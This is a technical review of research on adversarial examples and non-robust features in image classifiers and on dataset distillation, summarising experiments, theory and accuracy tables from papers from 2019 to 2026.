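An ordinary attack that pushes a picture of a dog towards "aeroplane" may make it slightly bluer, because aeroplanes usually appear against the sky. Blue is a genuine clue to aeroplanes, so other networks may respond to it too. Nakkiran wanted perturbations without such clues, which would fool one network only through its own quirks. His modified attack is the one that Crawford and colleagues later reused, here with a group of ten other ResNet-18 networks. It minimises

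L(f, x′, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x′, y)

where f is the target network, the fᵢ are the ten others, t is the false class and y the true one. The usual limit on the size of the change still applies. Nakkiran used 8/255 for L-infinity attacks and 2.5 for L2 attacks, the latter five times the limit that Ilyas and colleagues had used.

The table compares this attack with ordinary projected gradient descent (PGD). "Transfer" is the share of attacks that make a newly trained network give the same false class. The last two columns show how often a network trained on a fixed-shift set made with each attack gives ordinary test images their true label, and how often it gives them the shifted one.

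| Attack | Fools the target | Transfer | Matches true labels | Matches shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L-infinity | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Modified, L-infinity | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Modified, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The target network agrees with nearly all the labels in every one of these sets, but the networks trained on the modified sets learned to match the visible objects with the shifted labels, and almost nothing else. This is strong evidence against the idea that any examples labelled in agreement with a network are enough to reconstruct it. If they were, the modified sets would train a classifier as well as the ordinary ones do.

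This failure does not count against the milder claim that students learn some of their teacher's features. A student can learn only from patterns its own training makes it sensitive to, and Nakkiran's attack avoids the patterns that separately trained networks respond to. Someone who called the original result distillation could therefore have predicted this failure too.

Some of the drop under the fixed shift may come from extra non-robust dog features in the altered pictures of dogs. The second term of the formula rewards changes that make a dog look more like a dog to the ten other networks. Since the fixed shift labels dogs as frogs, these features would teach a new network to classify dogs as frogs. With random labels they would not, because dog features then don't predict any label. The 11.3% accuracy that Crawford and colleagues got with random labels is therefore cleaner evidence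 that the modified perturbations contain almost no usable information about the false class.

Nakkiran concluded that an attack can find either features or bugs, depending on how it searches. Engstrom and colleagues agreed and pointed out that his dataset fits the link they had found between transfer and learning.

They also argued that the useful patterns cannot be a minor by-product of ordinary attacks. If the patterns were minor, a network trained on the fixed-shift set would rely mainly on the visible objects, and in their experiment it did not. Nakkiran's results for ordinary attacks weaken this argument. With L2 attacks, the trained network matched the true labels only slightly more often than the shifted ones, and with L-infinity attacks it matched the shifted labels much more often. The network learned something from non-robust features in both cases, but whether those features outweighed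 the visible objects depended on the set-up.

Nakkiran also constructed a task with no fragile pattern. Each image is entirely black or entirely white, with a little noise in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On pixel values from −1 to +1, a simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of them, including those with wrong labels. A change of only 0.01 was then enough to change its answer for almost every test image. The network was robust when Nakkiran stopped the training after one pass through the data, so the vulnerability here came from memorising wrong labels.

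Nakkiran also considers the formal definition of a non-robust feature vacuous, because every dataset has such features under it. For any robust feature, one can invent a second function that has the same value on every real image but a different value right next to each of them. A tiny change to an image reverses the second function, so it counts as useful and non-robust. The accuracy of networks trained on relabelled images is better evidence than the definition, because it shows that real networks find and use such patterns.

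### How a perturbation can contain the training images

The proofs mentioned earlier also show how information about a whole dataset can end up in a change to one image. *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024) considers two classes, +1 and −1, and training images that are nearly at right angles to one another. After long training, a network with one hidden layer makes the same decisions as a linear classifier with weights

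w = Σ λₙyₙxₙ

where xₙ is a training image, yₙ its label and λₙ a positive number. These weights are themselves a picture, made by adding up the images of one class and subtracting those of the other. An attack on this boundary that aims for class t changes an image by εt · w/‖w‖, so every perturbation is a faint copy of w, with its sign reversed if t is −1.

Suppose a new network of the same kind trains on these altered images, with t as the label. If the altered images are also nearly at right angles to one another, its weights are again a sum of images multiplied by their labels. Multiplying the perturbation by its label gives t × εt · w/‖w‖ = ε · w/‖w‖, because t² = 1, so every example adds the same multiple of w. If the labels are random, the original images are added with random signs and largely cancel. The new network ends up with nearly the same boundary as the first.

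On this account, the images and the labelling model are compatible explanations, because the student learns a summary of the original training images that the labelling model had stored in its weights. The account fits the fixed shift less well, because there the underlying pictures all push the student towards the wrong answer and do not cancel out. The paper accounts for reversed labels only by also assuming that ordinary networks concentrate on non-robust features.

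The theory also predicts that the base images don't need to show anything. The same paper tested this by adding perturbations to random noise. This also rules out the possibility that the network learned from a real object in the background, such as a horse behind a frog labelled "horse". On artificial data with 10,000 dimensions, a network trained on 10,000 perturbed noise images classified 99% of the original examples correctly.

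Real image collections gave weaker results. The table shows accuracy on ordinary test images after training with L2 perturbations. The random labels here always differ from the true ones.

| Dataset | Real images, random label | Real images, fixed shift | Noise, random label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.9% | 38.4% | 27.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 54.8% | 25.1% | 30.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.1% | 42.8% | 10.2% |

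A network trained on noise with perturbations learned something about digits and clothing, but nothing about CIFAR-10. The paper suggests that noise may be too different from photographs for a network to learn features that work on photographs. In practice, then, the underlying images matter, and so does the type of perturbation. With an L-infinity limit, MNIST accuracy fell from 89.1% with random labels to 10.3% under the fixed shift, while CIFAR-10 accuracy under the fixed shift was 51.5%.

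Kumano and colleagues later dropped the requirement that training images be at right angles to one another. Their proof covers any data distribution but needs a very wide two-layer network whose weights hardly change during training. Each perturbation is again a weighted sum of the training images plus a remainder, and the images most similar to the one under attack get the most weight. A network trained on the perturbations gives the same answer as the original for any test image that is far enough from both networks' decision boundaries, provided the two boundaries also agree there. More pixels make these conditions easier to satisfy, but more training examples alone do not guarantee them. Kumano and colleagues note that their theory covers only the simplest features, the training images themselves, whereas deep networks also build more abstract features that attacks presumably exploit.

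*Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (Hayes, 2020) gives a reason not to trust such simple models too far. Hayes studies a linear classifier under adversarial training, in which the labels stay fixed and the attacker moves the examples. The two classes are clouds of points centred on +μ and −μ in every coordinate. If the permitted change ε is larger than μ, the attacker can push the average example onto the other class's side, which in effect mislabels nearly all the data, but the classifier can still learn the right rule.

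The reason can be seen in a model with a single weight θ, where any positive value gives the best possible accuracy. With the simple loss used earlier for the linear example, an average training step of size η changes θ by η(μ − ε) when θ is positive and by η(μ + ε) when it is negative. Hayes takes μ = 1, ε = 1.5 and η = 0.5, so positive weights fall by 0.25 and negative ones rise by 1.25. Starting just above zero, θ goes to about −0.25, then 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and back to zero. It is negative in only one step out of six, so training stopped at a random step will probably produce an accurate classifier. In one simulation with ε 20 times μ, test accuracy was still 84.06%, compared with a best possible 84.13%.

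When Hayes trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against changes of up to 127/255, about half the brightness range, its accuracy never rose above the 10% expected from guessing. He warns that results about robustness in simple settings may not carry over to real images. His linear classifier succeeds because the attacker reverses direction whenever the weight changes sign. This cannot happen with a relabelled dataset, whose images are fixed before training starts, so his result doesn't explain the relabelled images. It is still a good reason to test any linear explanation of them on real networks.

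### Agreement and dispute since 2019

Hardly anyone now disputes that ordinary attacks on CIFAR-10 networks add information to the images that a newly trained network can use to classify new photographs, or that a modified attack can fool the target network without adding that information. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* now cites Nakkiran's examples as a case that non-robust features do not explain. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the claim of useful non-robust features to medical images.

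Crawford and colleagues found further evidence that networks have two separate weaknesses. They used sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. With attacks limited to 1/255, the share of successful adversarial examples that barely affected other networks fell from 64.3% to 27.8%, but the network's features did not become more robust. The smallest change that introduced features of another class had an average L2 size of 0.38 with or without the method, compared with 1.61 for an adversarially trained network. They still think that feature-based examples and bugs probably lie on a continuous spectrum, and that some useful features may remain even in images made to exclude them.

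Researchers agree much less about why networks are vulnerable. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) explains the relabelling experiment geometrically, without dividing features into robust and non-robust. In its simplified version, with pictures of cats and guacamole, the attack moves all the cat pictures the same distance across the first network's boundary. The altered pictures form a new, warped surface, and the second network learns from labels that are wrong in a consistent way.

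Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, write that there is still no consensus on the basic mechanism behind adversarial examples. They propose superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and a small change to the input can disturb many of them at once. In toy models, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and adversarial training changed superposition. In a ResNet-18, they tested only whether adversarial training changes superposition, so their evidence that superposition causes vulnerability comes from the toy models.

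In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) measured the set of all possible images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, each such set extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, while real photographs of a class vary in only about 20. A set that large passes close to almost every image, so a small change is usually enough to enter it. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets were more robust. The closeness of these sets to most images may explain why adversarial examples are so easy to find, but it does not by itself explain why training on them teaches a second network to recognise real frogs.

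Researchers also disagree about how general non-robust features are. *Natural Jammers* (2026) summarises a 2023 argument that they are shortcuts which help only networks trained on labels. If so, the patterns are present in photographs, but their usefulness depends on how a network is trained. Vulnerability itself seems more widespread. Salvatore and colleagues found class regions of about 2,650 dimensions in CLIP, a model that learns by matching pictures with text, when they restricted it to images of CIFAR-10 size. *Natural Jammers* also identifies ordinary test photographs on which robust networks do better than standard ones, and argues that non-robust features can mislead a network even when nobody has tampered with the image.

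## Distilled images: a whole training set compressed into a few synthetic pictures

A relabelled dataset has as many images as the original, and making one requires a trained network. Dataset distillation produces a much smaller set by starting with a few random pictures and changing their pixels until a network trained on them does well on real images. Wang and colleagues give each synthetic picture a fixed class label, so despite the method's name, there is no student network imitating a trained teacher.

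### Changing pixels according to their effect on training

Wang and colleagues treat the trained weights as a function of the images. If a network starts with weights θ₀ and takes one gradient step of size η on the synthetic images x̃, its new weights are

θ₁ = θ₀ − η∇ℓ(x̃, θ₀)

where ℓ(x̃, θ₀) is the average loss on the synthetic images. The method looks for the x̃ and η that minimise

ℓ(x, θ₁)

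which is the loss of the new weights on the real training images x. Researchers call this a bilevel problem, because the search for good pixels contains a second optimisation, the training of the network. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Fill the synthetic images with random values and give each a label.
2. Draw a batch of real images and a batch of starting weights. If the images are for one network with known starting weights, use those weights every time.
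3. From each start, take one training step on the synthetic images.
4. Measure the loss of the resulting weights on the real images.
5. Compute how this loss would change with each synthetic pixel and with the step size. Adjust both to lower it, and return to step 2.

The calculation in the fifth step traces how each pixel affects the loss on the real images. The pixel influences the gradient on the synthetic images, that gradient determines the new weights, and the new weights determine the loss. Each link in this chain is differentiable, so gradient descent can adjust the pixels as it normally adjusts weights.

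A single step limits what a network can learn, so Wang and colleagues also used sequences of steps, each with its own images and step size, and ran through the sequence several times. Several steps worked much better than one step with the same number of images. However, optimizing the images then requires computing gradients back through every training step. This is called unrolling, and it takes a lot of time and memory.

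### Known and unknown starting weights

Wang and colleagues raised a network's accuracy on the MNIST test set from 12.90% to 93.76% by training it for three steps on the same ten synthetic images, one for each digit. Full training on the 60,000 real images gives about 99%. On CIFAR-10, training for 30 steps on 100 synthetic images raised accuracy from 8.82% to 54.03%, compared with about 80% for full training.

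These images were made for one network with known starting weights, and they work poorly with other starting weights. Wang and colleagues therefore made more sets, using new random starting weights in every round, and tested them on 200 networks not used to make the images. The table compares sets of 100 images, ten per class.

| Training images | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled for one known start | 96.6% | 54.0% |
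| Distilled for random starts | 79.5% | 36.8% |
| Cluster centres of real images | 76.4% | 22.5% |
| Random real images | 68.6% | 21.3% |

Knowing the starting weights makes a large difference. Digits distilled without that knowledge were only slightly better training data than cluster centres, which are averages of similar real digits. Accuracy also varied widely from one network to another, with a standard deviation of 8.1 percentage points. A method that used no network did better, getting 92.2% right by giving each test digit the label of the most similar cluster centres. The images distilled for random starts had a clearer advantage on CIFAR-10, where the same method reached only 29.4%.

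Distilled images made for one fixed set of starting weights often resemble random noise, while many of those made for random starting weights show recognisable features of their class, such as the outline of a ship. Among the latter, the images used in the first training steps are noisier than those used later.

### A model with two weights

A model with two weights shows why the starting weights matter. It takes two numbers, multiplies each by its weight and adds the results. Suppose training on the full dataset gives the weights (3, −2). The loss on an example is half the squared error, where the error is the prediction minus the target, so the gradient is the error times the input. A step of size 1 subtracts the gradient from the weights.

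If the model starts with weights (0, 0) and trains on the single example (3, −2) with target 1, it predicts 0. The error is −1, so the weights move by (3, −2) and reach the goal in one step. If the weights start at (1, 1), the same example has no effect, because the prediction is 3 − 2 = 1, which already equals the target.

A different example, (2, −3) with target 0, does work from (1, 1). The prediction is −1, the error is −1, and the weights move by (2, −3) to the goal. One example can move the weights only along its own direction, so it has to point from the start to the goal. Both successful examples equal the goal minus the start.

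In a linear image classifier, the weights for a class can be displayed as a picture, just as a training example can. If the starting weights are random, the goal weights minus the starting weights form a meaningful picture with random static subtracted from it, and strong static would hide the meaningful part. Wang and colleagues give a similar explanation for their noisy images, which is that an image made for one set of starting weights encodes both the training data and those weights.

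Now suppose that one example has to work for many starts, scattered evenly around (0, 0). The best choice, measured by average squared distance from the goal after the step, is (3, −2) again, but with target 13 and a step size of 1/13. Weights that start at (0, 0) still reach the goal exactly. Weights that start at (1, 1) move to about (3.77, −0.85), which is 1.4 away from the goal instead of 3.6. The random parts of the different starts have cancelled out, so the example points in the direction of the goal. Similar averaging would explain why images made for many starts can show class shapes, and also why they train a network less accurately, since they cannot correct for the particular weights of each start.

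With two examples, one gradient step can reach the correct weights from any starting point. The examples are (1, 0) with target 3 and (0, 1) with target −2, and the step has size 2 and uses their average loss. From (1, 1), the errors are −2 and 3, so the average gradient is (−1, 1.5) and the step leads to (3, −2). Any other starting point leads to the same weights because each example sets one weight to its correct value and leaves the other unchanged.

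Wang and colleagues prove that this is a general requirement for linear models. Let d be the matrix whose M rows are the synthetic inputs, each with D numbers, and let t be the list of their targets. One step from θ₀ gives

θ₁ = (I − (η/M) dᵀd) θ₀ + (η/M) dᵀt

where I is the identity matrix. If the best weights are unique, every start can lead to them only if the part multiplying θ₀ is zero. The matrix dᵀd must then be a multiple of the identity, which is impossible with fewer than D examples. A linear model of MNIST images would need 784 examples, one for each pixel, and a linear model of CIFAR-10 images would need 3,072. Extra training steps do not remove this requirement, because each one still moves the weights only along the directions of the examples.

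Real networks did better than this bound from random starts, with 100 images. These networks are not linear, and many different sets of weights can classify images well. Because of the bound, Wang and colleagues focused on starting weights that give similar losses and gradients.

A different training rule, ridge regression, can remove the dependence on the starting weights, because it penalizes large weights and solves for the best weights exactly. If we add half the squared length of the weights to the loss in our example, the one synthetic input (3, −2) with target 14 has (3, −2) as its exact solution. *Dataset Distillation Efficiently Encodes Low-Dimensional Representations* (Kinoshita, Nishikawa and Toyoizumi, 2026) reports that earlier theoretical work reduced the number of synthetic examples needed for linear ridge regression from the input dimension to one per class. The bound of Wang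 and colleagues is therefore larger because the synthetic examples have to overwrite unknown starting weights, not because the dataset is complicated.

Kinoshita and colleagues extend the theory to networks with one hidden layer. They consider inputs of d numbers where the correct output depends on only r directions in the input space. If the hidden layer has width L, distilled data containing about r²d + L numbers is enough to train a network that works well on new inputs. The network has about dL weights, so the distilled data can take up less space than the network. If it took up more, people could simply store the trained network instead. The proof assumes normally distributed inputs and a simple kind of target function, so it does not give the number of synthetic images needed to distill a set of photographs.

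### Starting from a trained network

Distilled images can also be used to fine-tune an existing network. Wang and colleagues adapted AlexNet, which had been trained on ImageNet, to two new datasets using one distilled image per class. On PASCAL-VOC, which contains everyday objects, it reached 70.75% accuracy, compared with 75.57% after fine-tuning on the full dataset and 19.41% with random real images. On CUB-200, which covers 200 species of birds, it reached 38.76%, compared with 41.21% with the full dataset and 7.11% with random real images.

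In these experiments the exact pre-trained weights were known. Wang and colleagues also took networks trained on photographs of house numbers and used 100 images to adapt them to the handwritten digits of MNIST. Distilled images made for one known network raised its accuracy to 96.2%. Distilled images made using 2,000 such networks gave 85.2% on networks not used to make them, compared with 84.6% for random real digits. The advantage was larger for networks trained on USPS, another collection of handwritten digits, with 92.7% for distilled images and 87.1% for random real ones. Networks that have learned a similar task can still differ too much for the same few synthetic images to work well on all of them.

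The method can also damage a network. Wang and colleagues replaced the loss on real images with one that favours classifying a chosen class as another while still getting the rest right. They optimised the synthetic images on 2,000 well-trained networks and tested them on 200 others, whose exact weights the attacker did not need. After one gradient step on the synthetic images, these networks misclassified many images of the chosen class. On CIFAR-10 the attack worked much better than training on real images with deliberately wrong labels, but on MNIST some sets of mislabelled digits worked about as well. Some clean-label poisoning attacks also optimise images through the training process, but their images must look correctly labelled.

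### Matching gradients and trajectories

Unrolling many training steps is expensive, so later methods use goals that are easier to compute. Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020), in *Dataset Condensation with Gradient Matching*, compare the gradient from the synthetic images with the gradient from real ones. If the two agree at every point of training, both sets will move the weights along the same path. The synthetic set S minimises

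E[Σ D(∇L_S(θₜ), ∇L_T(θₜ))]

where L_S and L_T are the losses on the synthetic and real sets, and θₜ are the network's weights after t rounds of training. D measures how far the two gradients differ in direction. It is one minus the cosine of the angle between them, computed separately for each unit of the network and then added up. The sum runs over the rounds of training, and E is the average over random starting weights.

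In each round, the algorithm draws real images of one class, computes the gradients on the real and synthetic images of that class, and adjusts the synthetic images to bring the two gradients closer. After doing this for every class, it trains the network a little on the synthetic images and begins the next round. The algorithm still has to differentiate a gradient with respect to the pixels, but only at the current weights, so it doesn't have to unroll a long chain of training steps.

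Zhao and colleagues compared the two methods on the original task with random starts and 100 images. Gradient matching reached 93.9% accuracy on MNIST and 39.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 79.5% and 36.8% for the original method. It ran twice as fast and used half the memory, and its MNIST results had a standard deviation of only 0.6 percentage points. Its images also looked like prototypes of their classes. MNIST is an easy test for such methods, though. With a different network and training procedure, Zhao and colleagues got 95.1% from 100 randomly chosen real digits and 97.4% from 100 synthetic ones.

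Matching one step at a time has a weakness. Each step on synthetic images can be slightly off, and over a long run the errors add up. Cazenavette, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Dataset Distillation by Matching Training Trajectories*, a team that includes all four authors of the original method, match longer stretches of training. They first train many networks on the real data and save their weights after every pass through it. They call each saved sequence an expert trajectory. The algorithm then copies the weights from a random point on one of these trajectories into a new network and trains it on the synthetic images for N steps. It compares the result with the expert's weights M steps further on, where M is much larger than N. The loss is

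‖θ̂ₜ₊ₙ − θ*ₜ₊ₘ‖² / ‖θ*ₜ − θ*ₜ₊ₘ‖²

where n and m stand for N and M, θ̂ are the weights trained on synthetic images and θ* are the expert's. A loss of 0 means that a few synthetic steps have taken the network exactly where many real steps took the expert. A loss of 1 means that the network is as far from that point as when it started.

The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy for networks of the same basic design trained from random starting weights. Training on all 50,000 images gives 84.8%.

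| Images per class | Random real images | Gradient matching | Trajectory matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.4% | 28.3% | 46.3% |
| 10 | 26.0% | 44.9% | 65.3% |
| 50 | 43.4% | 53.9% | 71.6% |

Both methods make distilled images less dependent on one particular set of starting weights, but trajectory-matched images still work best on the network design used to make them. With ten images per class, accuracy was about 64% for that design, 50.3% for a VGG network, 46.4% for a ResNet and 34.2% for an AlexNet.

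The expert trajectories also take a lot of computing time and storage. Cazenavette and colleagues trained 200 networks for CIFAR, which took eight hours on a graphics processor. Each needed about 60 megabytes, or about 12 gigabytes in total, while the CIFAR-10 training images take up about 150 megabytes uncompressed. This is worthwhile only if many people will reuse the distilled images, or if the aim is to study what such images can do.

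### Distillation in 2025 and 2026

Trajectory matching still works well with small networks, but it has not scaled to larger ones. In *Rethinking Dataset Distillation*, Dey, Sahdev and colleagues (2026) tested it on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs, using ten images per class and hard labels. A small network reached 20.1% accuracy when trained with the distilled images, compared with 11.4% with a selected set of real images and 6.9% with random real ones. With a ResNet-18, however, the matching loss stayed at about 0.999 for every set of images they tried, which means that training on the images brought the network almost no closer to the expert's weights. The loss was nearly constant even though the sets differed considerably in how well they trained the network. Optimising the images for 10,000 rounds with a closely related method hardly changed the loss or the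 accuracy.

Expert trajectories also remain slow to produce and take up a lot of storage. *Model Distribution-Aware Multimodal Dataset Distillation* reports that one recent trajectory method for models that combine images and text needs 78.6 hours of expert training and 16.6 gigabytes of storage, while methods that match the overall distribution of the data need 2 hours and none of that storage. In *Learning Text Targets for Generative Multimodal Dataset Distillation* (2026), trajectory matching improved as the matched stretch grew from 8 to 50 steps. The paper's main method unrolls the full training run on the synthetic data, as Wang and colleagues originally did, so it needs no experts.

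For large collections, researchers have largely turned to other approaches. One group of methods, described in *Difficulty-guided Sampling* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), uses a generative model, often a diffusion model, which turns random noise into realistic pictures. Researchers fine-tune or guide the model to produce images that are useful for training, instead of optimising each image separately. The method in *Condensing Large-Scale Datasets Directly with Minimal Information Loss* (2026) distils the whole of ImageNet in 80 minutes, so speed is no longer the main obstacle at this scale.

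It is less clear that the resulting images are better than a good choice of real ones. Mittal, Mehra and Kimball (2026), in *Rethinking Dataset Distillation for Classification*, compared seven recent methods with selected photographs from ImageNet. They trained ResNet-18 networks from random weights with hard labels:

| Images per class | Best distilled set | Best selected photographs | Random photographs |
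|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.6% | 18.9% | 9.3% |
| 50 | 39.3% | 43.5% | 39.2% |

The best selection method scores each photograph by how clearly a network favours its correct class during training, then picks a mix of easier and harder ones. It took 6 hours for either size of set, while the best distillation method took 12.8 hours for the smaller set and 51.7 for the larger. Distilled images did better, however, on an easy ten-class subset with ten images per class, where the best distilled set gave 60.0% and the best selected photographs gave 57.8%.

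Dey and colleagues tested five large-scale methods on ImageNet with hard labels and reached a similar conclusion. Only one reliably beat random photographs, and it works by joining patches of real photographs together. Many published results look better because a trained network supplies soft labels for the distilled images.

Distillation works much better when part of the network is already trained and stays fixed. In *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models*, Cazenavette, Torralba and Sitzmann (2025) used large models trained on images without class labels, or on images with text. They froze each model, trained only a new linear classifier on its features, and applied gradient matching to that classifier, giving it new random weights in every round. With DINO-v2, one of these models, a single synthetic image per class gave 75.0% accuracy on ImageNet, compared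 with 83.0% for the full training set. Much of this accuracy comes from the model itself, since one random photograph per class gave 50.3%, and the best way of choosing real photographs gave 69.5%.

A linear classifier on frozen features also makes the original bilevel problem much easier. In *Closed-Form Linear-Probe Dataset Distillation for Pre-trained Vision Models*, Peng and Li (2026) compute the trained classifier exactly with ridge regression, so they have no training steps to unroll and need no starting weights for the classifier. They then measure its loss on real images and adjust the synthetic pixels to lower that loss. On ImageNet, their method was about as accurate as the gradient-matching method, and in a test with DINO-v2 it ran about 14 times as fast and used less than an eighth of the memory.

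The images still depend on the frozen model used to make them. Gradient matching alone produced images that overfitted to that model and worked poorly with others. Cazenavette, Torralba and Sitzmann reduced this problem by building each image up from coarse to fine detail, and by randomly cropping and flipping it and adding noise during optimisation. With these changes, images made with DINO-v2 gave 54.1% accuracy with CLIP, compared with 63.0% for images made with CLIP itself and 31.7% for random photographs. But images made with CLIP were only slightly better than random photographs when used with another model, MoCo-v3, giving 39.5% accuracy compared with 38.8%. Images made with MoCo-v3 itself gave 63.2%.

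## What distilled images and soft labels contain

Many distilled images look like noise to a person, so they might only encode one network's weights. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What is Dataset Distillation Learning?*, using sets of 100 distilled CIFAR-10 images, ten per class, from four methods. The methods were gradient matching, trajectory matching, distribution matching, and an improved version of the original method, which unrolls the training run. Distribution matching gives the synthetic images the same average features as real ones in networks with random weights.

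### What trained networks recognise in distilled images

Yang and colleagues trained a network on real photographs and had it classify distilled images, the reverse of the usual test. It got all of the unrolled and trajectory-matched images right, and 70% to 80% of the others. It reached this accuracy after about 150 training steps, less than one pass through the photographs. It then stopped improving on the distilled images, while its accuracy on real test images kept rising. Distilled images therefore contain patterns that a network also learns from photographs, and it seems to learn these patterns first.

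Networks' predictions on real test images also suggest that distilled images summarise the beginning of training on the whole dataset, rather than a small part of the dataset in detail. Yang and colleagues compared each network trained on distilled images with two kinds of network of about the same accuracy. One kind had trained on all the photographs but stopped early, and the other had trained for longer on a random 0.5% to 5% of them. For all four distillation methods, the network trained on distilled images agreed more often with the networks that had stopped early.

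If so, training on distilled images should do little for a network that is past that stage. Yang and colleagues trained a network on photographs for 300 steps, then continued its training on distilled images. Unrolled and trajectory-matched images raised its accuracy by less than two percentage points. Images from the other two methods lowered it by 5% to 7%, so those images contain something harmful besides what a network learns early in training.

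To find out what single images contribute, they removed one distilled image at a time and retrained the network. The influence of a distilled image x_d on a test photograph x_t is

L(x_t; θ without x_d) − L(x_t; θ)

where L is the loss and θ are the weights after training on the whole distilled set. A large positive value means that the network does worse on the photograph without that distilled image. Yang and colleagues used a model that describes pictures, LLaVA, to list the objects and backgrounds in the test photographs, and checked whether the photographs that each image influenced most had something in common. Two of the unrolled images and one trajectory-matched image mainly helped with yellow cars. Others helped with cars in car parks, aircraft on the ground, or birds against a blue sky.

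The influence scores were similar when the researchers repeated the training with a different random seed, and fairly similar when they added the distilled image to 100 real photographs instead of to the other 99 distilled images. But they chose the descriptions after looking at the most influenced photographs, so the examples don't show how many of the 100 distilled images have such a clear subject. A distilled image's influence on a photograph also had little to do with how close the two were in a trained network's feature space, and someone comparing the pictures by eye would probably not have found the distilled image associated with yellow cars.

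### How distilled images differ from photographs

Some distilled images have pixel values outside the normal range of 0 to 1. When Yang and colleagues clipped the unrolled images to that range, the accuracy of a network trained on them fell from 58% to 44%. Screens cannot display values outside the range, so anyone who looks at these images sees an altered version of the training data.

Adding 2 to 50 real photographs per class to the ten distilled images could lower a network's accuracy, even though a network trained only on photographs improved steadily as it was given more of them. Yang and colleagues found similar problems with two newer distillation methods and on larger datasets.

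The images also work much less well for network designs other than the one used to make them. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy for two sets of 100 unrolled images, one optimised from random pixel values and the other from real photographs. The starting point did not affect the final accuracy of the design used for distillation, which reached 58% with the set that started from photographs. For each of the other designs, Yang and colleagues tried 1,000 random combinations of training settings and kept the best result.

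| Network design | Images started from random values | Images started from photographs |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 18.1% | 34.7% |
| VGG | 25.3% | 37.5% |
| VGG-19 | 22.6% | 32.5% |
| ResNet-34 | 18.8% | 25.6% |
| Vision transformer | 20.6% | 25.9% |

Two sets of images can therefore be equally good training data for one network design and differ widely in usefulness for others. The table also weakens the evidence that distilled images are meaningful. For their other experiments, Yang and colleagues used the set that started from photographs, because the set that started from random values was mostly grey and behaved worse outside the standard test. Some of what trained networks recognised in the unrolled images may have been left over from the starting photographs.

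Distribution matching, which involves no training run, loses less accuracy when its images are used to train a different architecture. *Hyperbolic Dataset Distillation* (2025) lists the method's CIFAR-10 accuracy with ten images per class as 48.9% on the original architecture, 42.1% on a VGG network, 41.2% on a ResNet-18 and 38.8% on an AlexNet. In *A Survey on Dataset Distillation*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2023) relay one explanation for why gradient matching transfers poorly, that real images with large gradients dominate what the synthetic images are optimized to match. *DIVER* (2026) still calls poor transfer a critical limitation of existing methods.

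Networks of several designs can recognise distilled images but learn little from them. A network already trained to recognise cars can pick out the car pattern in a distilled image and ignore the rest. A new network has not yet learned which patterns to ignore, and any pattern that fits the labels of ten images per class will lower its loss.

### How much of the success comes from soft labels

Yang and colleagues found no sign that a distilled image contains more information about other classes than a real photograph, but soft labels do contain information about other classes. An early extension of dataset distillation optimised the labels along with the pixels, and Geng and colleagues report that five synthetic images were enough to train a model to 92% accuracy on the ten digits of MNIST.

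Most methods that scale to ImageNet take their soft labels from a trained network. *A Label is Worth a Thousand Images in Dataset Distillation* (Qin, Deng and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) tests how much the synthetic images add by replacing them with randomly chosen photographs while keeping the labelling procedure of SRe²L, a leading method at the time. SRe²L gives each image 300 soft labels, one for each of 300 randomly altered versions. The table gives ImageNet accuracy for a ResNet-18.

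| Images per class | Photographs, hard labels | Photographs, 300 soft labels each | Synthetic images, 300 soft labels each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.9% | 25.8% | 21.3% |
| 50 | 20.4% | 54.3% | 46.8% |
| 200 | 37.8% | 57.7% | 57.0% |

The synthetic images added nothing here. With 1,000 classes, 300 soft labels for one image contain 300,000 numbers, about twice as many as the roughly 150,000 in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

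The result does not extend to every dataset. On CIFAR-10 with ten images per class, Qin and colleagues got 46.3% accuracy from random photographs with one soft label each, compared with 65.3% from trajectory matching and 69.4% from the best unrolling method. On Tiny ImageNet, Dey and colleagues compared trajectory-matched images with random photographs, using the same type of label for both. With hard labels, the trajectory-matched images were far better, as the previous section described. With one fixed soft label per image from the same teacher, both gave 26.1%. The teacher's labels apparently supplied whatever the optimised pixels had contributed when the labels were hard.

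*DD-Ranking* (2025) reports that networks trained on images of random noise with a teacher's soft labels reach accuracy well above chance. Dey and colleagues caution that noise would not work as well as photographs, even though the choice of photographs hardly matters once there are many soft labels.

The most accurate teacher does not give the most useful labels for a very small dataset. On Tiny ImageNet with one image per class, the best labels came from a teacher that Qin and colleagues stopped training after 11 passes through the data. For one photograph of a German shepherd, this teacher gave its highest probability, only 2%, to "bison". Softening a later teacher's labels with a higher temperature did not remove the advantage of stopping early, so it comes from the content of the labels and not only from their flatness.

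Qin and colleagues then kept a set of photographs fixed and optimised only their labels, without a teacher, by unrolling the student's training. The learned labels were closest to those of teachers stopped after about 13 passes with one image per class, and 25 passes with ten. This fits what Yang and colleagues found for distilled images. Whether a method optimises images or labels, a small distilled set seems to hold roughly what a network learns early in training.

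Qin and colleagues removed all images of one class but left its probabilities in the labels of other images. The student still recognised the class nearly as well as before, as Hinton and colleagues' student had with the missing threes. When they kept the images but deleted the class's probabilities from the labels of all other images, a student trained on one image per class got none of that class's test images right.

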